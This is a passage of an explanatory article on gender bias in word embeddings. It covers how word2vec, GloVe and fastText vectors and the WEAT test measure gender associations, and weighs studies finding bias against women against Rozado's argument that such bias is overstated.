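# Gender bias in word embeddings and whether bias against women is overstated

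## How word embeddings record gender and how the link is measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program computes a vector for every word in a vocabulary by processing a very large body of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Engineers have used embeddings since the early 2010s to represent the meanings of words in software such as web search and programs that read CVs.

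The lists also reflect how people write about women and men. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, reported that a popular embedding associated "computer programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women, and many studies of bias against women followed. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, replied that the same embeddings also associate many unflattering words with men, and that the concern about women was "perhaps overstated". Judging between these claims requires some knowledge of where the numbers come from and what the tests measure.

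### From text to vectors

Word embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists had this idea long before anyone built an embedding. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, give the example of "plate" and "bowl", which appear in much the same sentences. The program's only input is the neighbouring words, so nobody has to tell it that both are dishes.

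Three training methods account for most of the embeddings in this dispute. The best known is word2vec, developed by a team at Google. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) refined its skip-gram version, which trains vectors to predict the words near a given word. The program moves through the text word by word. If it reaches "nurse" and "hospital" is nearby, it computes a score for the pair by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results (the dot product). It then adjusts both vectors slightly to raise the score. Next it draws a few random words, such as "gravel" and "treaty", and adjusts the vectors to lower their scores with "nurse". For a large text, two to five random words per real pair are enough. After billions of these adjustments, a word's vector summarizes the contexts in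 which the word appears.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start instead from a table that counts how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole text. Their example is "ice" and "steam". In a text of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about a twelfth as likely. "Water" and "fashion" came out close to even, "water" because it goes with both and "fashion" because it goes with neither. The meaning sits in the ratio. GloVe training therefore fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a constant for each, comes as close as possible to the logarithm of their count. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction that records such ratios. With "she" and "he" in place of "ice" and "steam", and k for any other word:

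(she − he) · k ≈ log [ chance of k near "she" / chance of k near "he" ]

This holds only approximately and up to a constant that is the same for every k. Strictly speaking, it applies to a second vector that each word has for its role as a neighbour. It still explains why a single direction in an embedding can represent gender.

The third method, fastText, extends skip-gram to the spelling of words. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) give a vector to every run of three to six letters and represent a word as the sum of its pieces. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of "where", whose three-letter pieces include "whe", "her" and "ere". The method marks the beginnings and ends of words, which keeps the "her" inside "where" separate from the pronoun, but "policewoman" does share pieces with "woman". FastText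 can also produce a vector for a word that never occurred in the training text.

*word2vec Explained* (2014) answers the question of why the method works with "We don't really know". It then offers an intuition, which it calls "very hand-wavy", for why words with similar contexts get similar vectors: training raises the score of each word with its real neighbours, so two words with many neighbours in common get pushed the same way. Short vectors help, because a typical one has 300 numbers while the vocabulary may run to millions of words, which leaves no room to store each pair separately. The theory has since become somewhat firmer. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, build on a proof by Levy and Goldberg that skip-gram implicitly compresses a table of word co-occurrence statistics, much as GloVe does openly.

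Two words can have similar vectors even if they don't often appear side by side. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual. A simple count of adjacent words would therefore associate "nurse" with men and "quarterback" with women. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to "woman", because the wider contexts in which it appears resemble those of words for women.

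All these embeddings are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. Newer language models compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) notes that similar biases appear in these contextual models. Static embeddings are still used where data or computing power is scarce, or where researchers want something they can inspect. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on newer text for such purposes in *A New Pair of GloVes*.

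### Cosine similarity and the gender axis

The usual measure of how closely two words are associated is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

For the two-number vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. It ignores length, and many researchers first rescale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

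A single cosine says little about gender. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man", since all three are words for human beings. What Bolukbasi and colleagues treat as a sign of bias is that the two distances differ. A gender axis turns that difference into one number per word. Rozado builds it from seed words, the words that stand for each gender, with all vectors at length 1:

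1. Add the vectors of the male seed words, such as "man", "men" and "male", and rescale the sum to length 1. This is the male pole, M.
2. Do the same with "woman", "women" and "female" to get the female pole, F.
3. Subtract M from F. The result points from the male words towards the female ones.
4. Rescale it to length 1. This is the gender axis, G.
5. Project any other word w onto the axis by taking the dot product w · G.

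Male and female seed words have nearly everything in common except gender, so subtracting the male vectors from the female ones cancels most of what they share and leaves a gender direction. Projecting another word's vector onto this direction gives that word's gender association, which is positive towards women and negative towards men. In a typical embedding, "midwife" has a positive score and "priest" a negative one.

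The result is closely tied to cosine similarity, because the position of w equals

[cos(w, F) − cos(w, M)] / (distance between F and M)

A hypothetical word has a cosine of 0.30 with the female pole and 0.24 with the male pole. If the poles have a cosine of 0.82 with each other, the distance between them is 0.6, and the word's position on the gender axis is (0.30 − 0.24)/0.6 = 0.10. A word at zero is equally close to both poles.

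The Stanford NLP Group, which maintains GloVe, expects the differences man − woman, king − queen and brother − sister to be roughly equal, and a second common method uses this similarity to find a gender direction. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) takes the difference within each of several pairs, such as he–she and man–woman, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which those differences are strongest. Ethayarajh and colleagues project word vectors onto a direction of this kind but keep the vectors at their original length, because they argue that length carries information too. *Is She Even Relevant?* describes a more recent variant, which trains a classifier to separate clearly female words from clearly male ones and uses the direction at right angles to the boundary between them.

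### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists have long measured associations in people with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words with two keys, and they tend to be faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) carried the design over to embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs four lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For gender, X might hold science words, Y arts words, A male words and B female words. The building block is the association of one word w with the attributes:

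s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

Caliskan and Lewis illustrate this with "home". Its similarities to three male words are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25, and to three female words 0.78, 0.70 and 0.80. The averages are 0.21 and 0.76, so s is −0.55, and the minus sign means that "home" leans female. (With the male words in A, the sign runs opposite to that of Rozado's axis.) WEAT then compares the two target sets:

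d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

The effect size, d, is the gap between the two sets in units of the spread among the words. The p-value comes from a permutation test. The researcher splits the pooled target words into halves in every possible way and finds the share of splits with a larger gap than the real one. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 splits.

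The one-word version drops the second target set and divides by a different spread:

d(w) = s(w, A, B) / standard deviation of the cosines of w with all words in A and B

In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) use it to score every word in a vocabulary for gender, and require at least eight words in each attribute set so that the set represents its concept properly. The three-word lists for "home" are too short to meet that requirement, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. The standard deviation of the six similarities is about 0.28, and dividing −0.55 by this gives about −2.

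Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't apply well to WEAT. In the flowers-and-insects test, 32 human participants gave an effect size of 1.35 and the GloVe embedding gave 1.50, but Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan warn that the two numbers do not mean the same thing, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. Because WEAT also divides by the spread, a large effect size indicates a consistent difference but not necessarily a large one. If every similarity for "home" were a tenth as large, the gap between the averages would shrink from 0.55 to 0.055, but the effect size would still be about −2. With lists of equal size, the effect size also cannot go beyond 2 or −2, and Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a WEAT with a single word in each target set always returns exactly one of those two values, however small the similarities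 are.

A d of zero does not show that the words are free of gender bias either. If X and Y each contain one word that leans male and one that leans female, by the same amounts in both lists, their averages are equal and d is zero, even though every word has a gender association. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves the general point, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) concludes that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that none exists.

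### Testing a whole lexicon

WEAT's lists of pleasant and unpleasant words contain 50 words in total. Rozado instead used sentiment lexicons, which are long lists of words that people have labelled positive or negative. His main one, the Harvard General Inquirer, supplied 3,623 words. Some words had both positive and negative entries, such as "fun", which is positive for enjoyment and negative in "making fun". For these he kept the label of the more common use. He then projected every word onto the gender axis and calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the labels and the positions, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the items. To check the method, he ran it on axes with an undisputed good end, such as death to life and dictatorship to democracy, and the positive words tended to fall at the expected end.

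Six words are enough to show the calculation. The positions are invented, and the female side is positive.

| Word | Label | Position on the axis | Rank of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| murderer | negative | −0.15 | 1 |
| cruel | negative | −0.05 | 2 |
| honest | positive | −0.02 | 3 |
| sad | negative | 0.04 | 4 |
| kind | positive | 0.12 | 5 |
| lovely | positive | 0.20 | 6 |

The positive words have an average rank of 4.67 and the negative words 2.33. When the labels are ranked, the three negative words tie at 2 and the three positive words tie at 5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.68, so the positive words generally lie further towards women. The highest possible correlation here is 0.88 rather than 1, because labels with only two values cannot exactly match six distinct positions.

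Two of these words go against the overall result. "Honest", a positive word, lies slightly on the male side, and "sad", a negative word, lies slightly on the female side. Someone who quoted only those two would report that the embedding favours men. Software that relied on the vector for "honest" would still be working with −0.02, whatever the values for the other five words.

The correlation also doesn't depend on where the words lie relative to zero. If 0.30 were subtracted from all six positions, every word, including "lovely", would be on the male side, but their order and the correlation of 0.68 would stay the same. So positive words could lean more towards women than negative words do, even in an embedding that associates nearly all words with men.

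Six words are too few to establish a link. There are 20 ways to assign three positive labels among six words, and two of them give a correlation of 0.68 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in ten. Large lexicons solve this problem, but they make even very weak correlations statistically significant. With 3,623 words, a correlation of little more than 0.04 passes the usual 1 per cent threshold for a single test, so the size of the correlation is more informative than its significance.

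### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers add the word "bias" when they interpret the results of these formulas. It isn't part of the formulas themselves, and researchers use it to mean at least three different things.

"Bias" most commonly means any departure from equal association. Ethayarajh and colleagues formally define a word as unbiased with respect to a pair such as "male" and "female" if its co-occurrence statistics with the two are the same. They note that this definition doesn't distinguish acceptable associations from unacceptable ones, so "queen" counts as biased along with "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues narrow the definition by exempting words that refer to one gender by definition, such as "brother". Rozado treats equal association as the field's working standard and applies it to positive and negative words. He reasons that if an unequal distance from "programmer" is bias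 against women, then an unequal distance from negative words is bias against men.

"Bias" can also mean a departure from the facts. On this view, an embedding that places "plumber" nearer to men has recorded something true, because most plumbers are men. Rozado would like a separate term for models that "simply capture empirically valid but nonuniform statistical structure", and Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan likewise call some associations "veridical". However, text is a poor sample of the world. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) observes that people mention heads more often than kidneys, though most people have one head and two kidneys. Researchers can check the gender association of "plumber" against labour statistics, but they have no such data for a good part of any sentiment lexicon, including words like "lovely".

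Finally, bias can mean an association that harms someone. Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software for *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) and found that the papers' motives were often vague. They ask researchers to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Even a flattering association can be harmful. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a link between women and "attractive" can work against women if it weakens their link to "professional".

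Whether a word's association counts as bias, and against whom, can depend on which of the three meanings is used. Rozado lists "plumber" among the less prestigious words that lie nearer to men, to offset examples like "programmer" and "engineer". The association is unequal, so it is bias by the field's usual standard. It matches the workforce, so it is not a factual error. If a firm used the embedding to rank applicants for a plumbing job, the association would put women at a disadvantage.

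## The case that embeddings are biased against women

By 2016 hundreds of papers had dealt with word embeddings, and Bolukbasi and colleagues complained that "none of these papers have recognized how blatantly sexist the embeddings are". In their view, which other researchers have since extended, embeddings associate women with the home and their looks, and men with paid and prestigious work, so software that relies on embeddings may treat women worse. There is much more evidence that embeddings contain these associations than that software treats women worse because of them.

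### Occupations in the Google News embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. One might have hoped for little bias there, they remark, because many of the writers were professional journalists. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries, kept the lower-case words and short phrases, and ended up with 26,377. They then projected the names of occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she", leaving out words like "businesswoman" whose spelling gives the gender away. They preferred this pair to "man" and "woman" partly because "man" can also mean mankind. These were the twelve occupations at each end:

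| Furthest towards "she" | Furthest towards "he" |
|---|---|
| homemaker | maestro |
| nurse | skipper |
| receptionist | protege |
| librarian | philosopher |
| socialite | captain |
| hairdresser | architect |
| nanny | financier |
| bookkeeper | warrior |
| stylist | broadcaster |
| housekeeper | magician |
| interior designer | fighter pilot |
| guidance counselor | boss |

The women's column is mostly care, beauty and office support work, and its first entry is not a paid job. Many entries in the men's column involve command or learning. The men's entries tend to be more prestigious, though there are exceptions, such as magician in the men's column and librarian in the women's. It is disputed whether this tendency holds beyond the two extremes.

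To test whether people recognized the pattern, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers in the United States to judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these ratings and the occupations' positions in the embedding was 0.51. They call this strong, though the embedding and the raters could still differ on many occupations with a correlation of that size. Agreement was better on 100 words that other workers had offered as gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". The embedding placed 89 per cent of these words closer to the pronoun, "she" or "he", that matched the stereotype.

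"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" also repeated the projection with a GloVe embedding of general web text. The two embeddings ordered the occupations very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not a quirk of news writing or of word2vec. The embeddings agreed with each other much more closely than the word2vec embedding agreed with the raters, which is a little odd. The embeddings may share some pattern besides the stereotypes people recognize, although noise in the ratings of ten people would also produce this gap.

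For a single figure, the paper defines the direct bias of an embedding. It takes a list N of words that ought to be neutral, and a gender direction g computed from ten pairs such as she–he and daughter–son:

DirectBias = average over all words w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any overlap with the gender direction counts as full bias. With c = 1, the result is the average size of the overlap, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupations have a substantial gender component. Two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the occupations overlapped with gender about 1.7 times as much as expected by chance. The formula ignores whether an occupation leans female or male, so "nurse" and "captain" both raise the score,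 and it would still be 0.08 if every occupation leaned the other way. The score is evidence that occupations have gender associations, but the claim that these are bad for women has to be based on which occupations lean female and which lean male.

### The 150 analogies

Analogies made the paper famous. The usual analogy task supplies three words and looks for a fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only "she" and "he" and had a program search the whole vocabulary for pairs x and y such that she is to x as he is to y. It scored each pair by

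cos(she − he, x − y)

and gave a score of zero to any pair more than a distance of 1 apart, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of more than 60 degrees. The limit is necessary because the highest score otherwise tends to go to an extreme word. For the vast majority of words, the most "female" partner in the whole vocabulary turned out to be "her", which makes for a useless analogy.

Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of the 150 top-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least half of the workers accepted 72 pairs as appropriate, among them queen–king, convent–monastery and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer. The paper counts 29 pairs as stereotyped. It gives the threshold as five votes in one place and a majority in another, and the published votes fit a majority. Several more pairs, including hairdresser–barber and glamorous–flashy,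 got exactly five stereotype votes. About a third of the 150 pairs fell into neither group.

Midwife–doctor was the only pair that all ten workers called a stereotype. Sewing–carpentry, registered nurse–physician and housewife–shopkeeper got nine votes each. Many of the 29 pairs concern work, and others concern looks and manner, such as blond–burly, petite–lanky, giggle–chuckle and cosmetics–pharmaceuticals. Lovely–brilliant got only four votes and so missed the list, but it is perhaps the clearest example of the complaint about looks, since it pairs a compliment on a woman's appearance with one on a man's mind.

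Stereotypes made up 19 per cent of the strongest she–he analogies. The method selects pairs for their gender contrast, so this figure does not mean that 19 per cent of the embedding is stereotyped. The method is also flawed because it returns its best 150 pairs whether or not good ones exist. It was still a very effective demonstration, because readers who would dismiss a cosine of 0.08 can immediately see what is wrong with nurse–surgeon.

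### Career and family, science and the arts

Caliskan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently and without analogies. They used a ready-made GloVe embedding of 840 billion words of web text. Training their own would have given them a chance to influence the outcome, and they wanted to measure what real applications were likely to contain. They also took their word lists from psychologists' Implicit Association Tests, so they had little say in which words to compare. Three of their tests concern gender, with eight words in each list:

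| What the test compares | Effect size in the embedding | Effect size in people | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, by closeness to career and to family | 1.81 | 0.72 | about 39,000 |
| Maths and arts, by closeness to male and to female words | 1.06 | 0.82 | about 28,000 |
| Science and arts, by closeness to male and to female words | 1.24 | 1.47 | 91 |

In each case, male terms were more strongly associated with career, maths or science than female terms were. The p-values ranged from about 0.001 for career and family to 0.018 for maths and arts. The effect size of 1.81 is close to the maximum of 2, so male and female names separated almost completely, though not necessarily by a wide margin. The two columns of effect sizes use different scales.

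Caliskan and colleagues stress that they replicated "every association documented via the IAT that we tested", including harmless ones such as a preference for flowers over insects. This makes the gender results hard to dismiss as an accident of a few words. A method that recovers how people feel about flowers and weapons has probably also recovered something real about how they write about women and men. In the published abstract, they write that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". Their figures for occupations also closely followed the share of women in each.

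A WEAT score is a difference between two differences, so it doesn't show which association produced it. A score of 1.81 could mean that women's names lie very close to family words while men's names lie no closer to career words than women's do, or the reverse. The first would support the complaint that embeddings confine women to the home, and the second the complaint that they shut women out of work. Later studies measured the two associations separately.

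### Children's speech, television and old books

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, asked whether the pattern was specific to adults writing on the internet. They trained separate fastText embeddings on seven bodies of English text, totaling 65 million words: speech by children aged about three on average, parents' speech to those children, children's books, children's films and television, adults' books, adults' films and television, and adults' telephone conversations.

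Averaged over the seven corpora, women were associated with home and men with work at an effect size of 0.76. Women were associated with reading and men with maths at 0.55, and women with arts and men with science at 0.44. A fourth test found women closer than men to good words, at 0.53, which critics of the case can also cite. Charlesworth and colleagues then scored each half of every comparison separately. "Work" words were closer to men and "home" words closer to women, by roughly similar amounts, so this evidence supports both the complaint about work and the complaint about home.

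The averages hide a lot of variation. Fewer than a third of the 28 separate results (four tests in seven bodies of text) were statistically significant, and a few ran against the stereotype. In children's films and television, science words were associated more with women than with men (−0.44). In parents' speech to small children, the link between women and home disappeared. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that mothers at home with a child say things like "mommy needs to work" as often as they talk about fathers and offices. Small bodies of text produce noisy embeddings, which is one reason to trust the averages more than the single results. Still, the results range from −0.44 to 1.62, so "consistent" overstates how alike they are.

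They also scored 82 occupations and 170 character traits. Of the occupations, 79 per cent had at least a small gender association, and 62 per cent of them leaned male. "Nurse", "maid" and "dressmaker" were the most female, and "machinist", "excavator" and "agriculturalist" the most male. "Engineer" leaned male, as is usually reported, but "programmer" and "physician" leaned female. There is so little text for rare words that the result for "programmer" is weak evidence either way, but it does show that the male association of "programmer", the best-known example in this literature, does not hold across all English text.

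The traits most associated with men were "strong", "serious", "frank", "stable" and "independent", and those most associated with women were "retiring", "pleasant", "affectionate", "gentle" and "shy". Most of the individual associations were not statistically significant, but the overall ordering was similar to people's own judgments. An older survey had recorded how many adults called 23 of the traits masculine or feminine, and its results had a correlation of 0.72 with the embeddings. None of the female traits is an insult, but the worry is that an employer looking for someone strong, serious and independent would find those words associated with men.

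In *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019) used ready-made embeddings of digitized books, one for each decade from 1800 to 2000. For each decade, they measured how much closer career, science, family and arts words were to male words than to female ones, and averaged the sizes of the four gaps. The average fell from 0.054 to 0.019. In the last decade, career and science words were still closer to male words, and family and arts words were still closer to female words. At the fitted rate of decline, 0.0014 per decade, the remaining gap would take about another 14 decades to close.

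The gap narrowed over two centuries because women's words moved closer to career and men's words moved closer to family. The link between women and family did not change significantly, and neither did the link between men and career. The pattern for women resembles what sociologists call the second shift, in which women take on paid jobs and keep most of the housework. However, Jones and colleagues had also predicted that women would move towards career faster than men towards family, and the data did not support that.

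The researchers caution that most recognized scientists in 1850 were men, so even a neutral observer would have written mainly about men, and the embeddings cannot separate that fact from prejudice. The books they studied also came from university libraries and stopped at 2000. They conclude that if newer text is less stereotyped, systems that learn from it should become less biased too, which is a more hopeful view than that of most writers who argue that embeddings are biased. It is also a concession, because it makes the size of the problem depend on the age of the text.

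### "Person" and "man"

The studies so far measure which topics are associated with which gender. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested for a more basic bias, the masculine default. Philosophers and linguists have long argued that people treat men as the standard human beings and women as a special case. If so, words like "person" should occur in contexts that resemble those of "man" more than those of "woman".

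Bailey and colleagues listed 30 words for people in general (such as "someone", "human" and "humanity"), 38 for women and 36 for men. Six raters who did not know the hypothesis checked the lists. In a fastText embedding trained on 630 billion words from the web, the words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, with an effect size of 0.465. The average cosines differed by 0.017, a small gap in absolute terms.

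This pattern has held up under more checks than most results in the field. English has used "he" and "man" for people of either sex, which could have produced the pattern, but Bailey and colleagues still found it after removing such words. They also found it after removing any other single word, when they used GloVe vectors, and in an embedding of medical research papers and clinical notes. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web text.

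They then tested 178 character traits from the psychology of stereotypes and 252 verbs for what people do. Overall, both the traits (0.194) and the verbs (0.264) were closer to men. Words for women were closer to traits that people consider typical of women, such as "gentle", than to traits considered typical of men, such as "forceful". Words for men were about equally close to both kinds. WEAT cannot detect this asymmetry because it measures a difference between two differences. The embedding associated men with the whole range of human character and women with a narrower part of it. That range includes faults such as "arrogant" and "greedy" as well as virtues such as "rational" and "witty", so a masculine default can bring both closer to men.

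Bailey and colleagues found that traits were closer to men on average, which is in some tension with the results on children's and adults' language, where Charlesworth and colleagues found 76 per cent of their traits on the female side. The two studies used different texts and different gender words. Charlesworth and colleagues relied more on words like "mommy" and "grandma", while Bailey and colleagues used more general terms. Yet both teams offer the masculine default as an explanation. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that women attract more descriptions because they depart from the default, and Bailey and colleagues argue that men attract more because they are the default. Since the idea can explain either result, neither result supports it much. The closeness of "person" to "man" is much better evidence for it.

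### From association to disadvantage

Biased embeddings can cause harm when they are used in applications such as web search. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory offered 127 student pages that differed only in the names. An embedding helps the search engine find pages that a literal match would miss, because it relates "phd student" to "graduate research assistant". But it also places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones. If two pages are identical except that one has "John" and the other "Mary", the embedding ranks John's page higher. Employers and journalists who start at the top of the list then find John. This makes women harder to recognize as computer scientists and widens the existing gender gap that the embedding learned from text.

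The example is hypothetical. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test a search engine, and a real one would combine the embedding with other signals that might outweigh it. But the reasoning holds when two candidates are otherwise equal, because a tiny difference then decides their order, and does so the same way each time. For this reason, the paper allows for the strict version of its bias score, with c = 0, since even a slight preference by gender may be unacceptable when software chooses between people.

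Removing names from CVs would not necessarily hide applicants' gender from a program, which could still pick it up from a hobby. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this kind of indirect bias, in which two gender-neutral words are close together because both are associated with the same gender. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.12, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction, gender contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the 0.12. Removing the gender component from both and rescaling them lowers the cosine to about 0.03, so gender accounted for roughly 73 per cent of the similarity. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" was among the occupations closest to the "softball" end of a line from "football" to "softball", and by this calculation 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball" came from gender. For "pitcher", which is a softball position, the figure was −1 per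 cent.

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that embeddings should be corrected even if they merely reflect society, rather than left alone while society is reformed. They say that computers should at least not make matters worse, and that less biased software might help a little. They concede that the link between programmers and men could be useful information in some applications, but given the risk they would "err on the side of neutrality". They also argue that neutrality does little harm to an embedding's usefulness. Their method subtracts the gender component from words that ought to be neutral and keeps it in words like "queen". Afterwards the share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19 to 6 per cent, and "he is to doctor as she is to" produced "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point, which makes it hard to defend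 the stereotypes as necessary for a useful tool.

Caliskan and colleagues also warned that programs for screening CVs could absorb stereotypes and produce prejudiced results, and noted that popular translation services already showed some of the same associations. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three, said in the University of Bath's *Biased bots* that AI systems "may be perpetuating historical patterns of bias" that society might be trying to leave behind. Bailey and colleagues expect the masculine default to spread in the same way into translation, search and the ranking of posts. They add that it would persist in these systems even if everyone alive stopped thinking of men as the default human, because the systems learned from text people had already written.

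The associations have also turned up in embeddings newer than those in these studies. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) reported statistically significant links between gender and occupation in a job-matching model and in MPNet, an established sentence-embedding model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied WEAT to two current embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. They used 40 invented job advertisements, half full of assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half full of cooperative ones such as "supportive". The assertive advertisements were closer to male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

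Kitahara and Yamaguchi also prompted six small language models to act as recruiters and rate, out of ten, how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Women averaged 6.72 for the assertive jobs and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant. Women therefore scored slightly lower than men for assertive jobs and clearly higher for cooperative ones, which looks more like steering women toward cooperative jobs than penalizing them in general. The embeddings came from different models, so the experiment cannot establish that the embeddings caused the ratings.

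Researchers who argue that embeddings are biased against women have feared something close to steering from the start. The jobs with assertive advertisements had titles like "Regional Director", and the jobs with cooperative advertisements had titles like "Patient Care Coordinator". If an embedding places women's names near "family" and "nurse" and men's names near "career" and "architect", a program that uses it to match people to jobs will tend to offer women the care jobs and men the jobs with power and good pay. This can happen without anyone intending it, and women who never see the other advertisements have no way of knowing about it.

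## The case that bias against women is overstated

Rozado, of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, argues that researchers had generalized from a small number of words, many of them names of professions, to how embeddings treat women overall. He tested thousands of positive and negative words and found that the positive ones tended to lie nearer to women and the negative ones nearer to men. He argues that, by the field's own definition of bias, embeddings are biased against men overall. He accepts that they associate "programmer" and "engineer" with men, and writes that biased associations between women and certain words "certainly do exist".

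### A survey of 28 papers

To survey earlier research, Rozado searched four academic search engines in April 2019 for "word embeddings bias" and "word vectors bias". He found 28 papers whose abstracts clearly dealt with the subject; 26 discussed gender bias and 15 discussed racial or ethnic bias. About a tenth touched on age or religion, and none dealt with political views or sexual orientation. Nineteen of the 26 papers on gender described bias that harms women, and none discussed the possibility that embeddings might be biased against men.

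Rozado's 2019 preprint of the same study, *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Word Embedding Models Using Large Sentiment Lexicons*, gave slightly different totals. Of 29 papers, 27 raised gender bias and 21 described harm to women. No paper in either version considered harm to men.

He classified the papers by their titles, abstracts and introductions, so he would have missed a result about men that appeared only in a table near the end. The survey is therefore good evidence of what researchers thought worth announcing, but weaker evidence of what they found. It also can't show that they were wrong to concentrate on women, because the count would still be zero if embeddings did men no harm.

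### Seven embeddings and 17 sentiment lexicons

Rozado took seven publicly available pretrained embeddings and scored each on nine standard tests of quality, such as completing analogies and judging how similar two words are.

| Method | Training text | Size (billions of words) | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 100 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia and news archives | 6 | 0.47 |
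| GloVe | Twitter | 27 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | Web pages, smaller collection | 42 | 0.49 |
| GloVe | Web pages, larger collection | 840 | 0.49 |
| fastText | Web pages | 600 | 0.57 |
| fastText | Wikipedia, news and other web text | 16 | 0.58 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found "homemaker" and "maestro" at opposite ends of the gender axis in the Google News embedding, and Caliskan and colleagues used the larger GloVe embedding, trained on web pages. Rozado studied the same embeddings but asked a different question, so his different conclusion isn't simply due to the choice of embeddings.

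He also built several gender axes in each embedding. The preprint lists the seed words for five:

- "man", "men", "male" and "males" against "woman", "women", "female" and "females"
- 18 words for male relatives, such as "father" and "uncles", against the 18 female equivalents
- "boy" and "boys" against "girl" and "girls"
- "masculine" and "masculinity" against "feminine" and "femininity"
- 200 first names for each sex, taken from the most popular names of American children born in the 1960s

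Another 16 axes covered race, religion, age, wealth, looks, sexual orientation and politics. For each axis in each embedding, Rozado calculated the rank correlation between a word's position on the axis and its positive or negative label, using the 3,623 words of the Harvard lexicon. On a gender axis, a correlation above zero means that positive words lie closer to the female end than negative words do.

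He checked the method on axes with an undisputed good end, such as death to life. This was a fairly easy test, because many negative words are about death, illness or oppression. It confirms that the method detects a strong contrast between good and bad, but it doesn't show how to interpret a weak one.

The other 16 lexicons ranged from the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words of WEAT to a lexicon of more than 7,000 words designed for social media. Together, the 17 lexicons contained 15,635 different words, 9,181 of them negative. Their results agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the various axes, and Rozado concludes that they all measure much the same thing. Some of this agreement was inevitable because the lexicons overlap. The sizes in the preprint add up to about 30,300 entries, so the average word appears in about two lexicons. Seven of the 17, including the main one,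 come from the General Inquirer.

The content of some of these lexicons is a bigger complication. One contrasts hostility with affiliation, another conflict with cooperation, and a third "mean" character traits with "nice" ones. If the positive words in such a list are more closely associated with women, the result is hard to distinguish from the stereotype that women are gentle and supportive. Charlesworth and colleagues found traits like these at the female end of their list. A critic of gender stereotypes would expect this result on these lists and could count it as further evidence of stereotyping.

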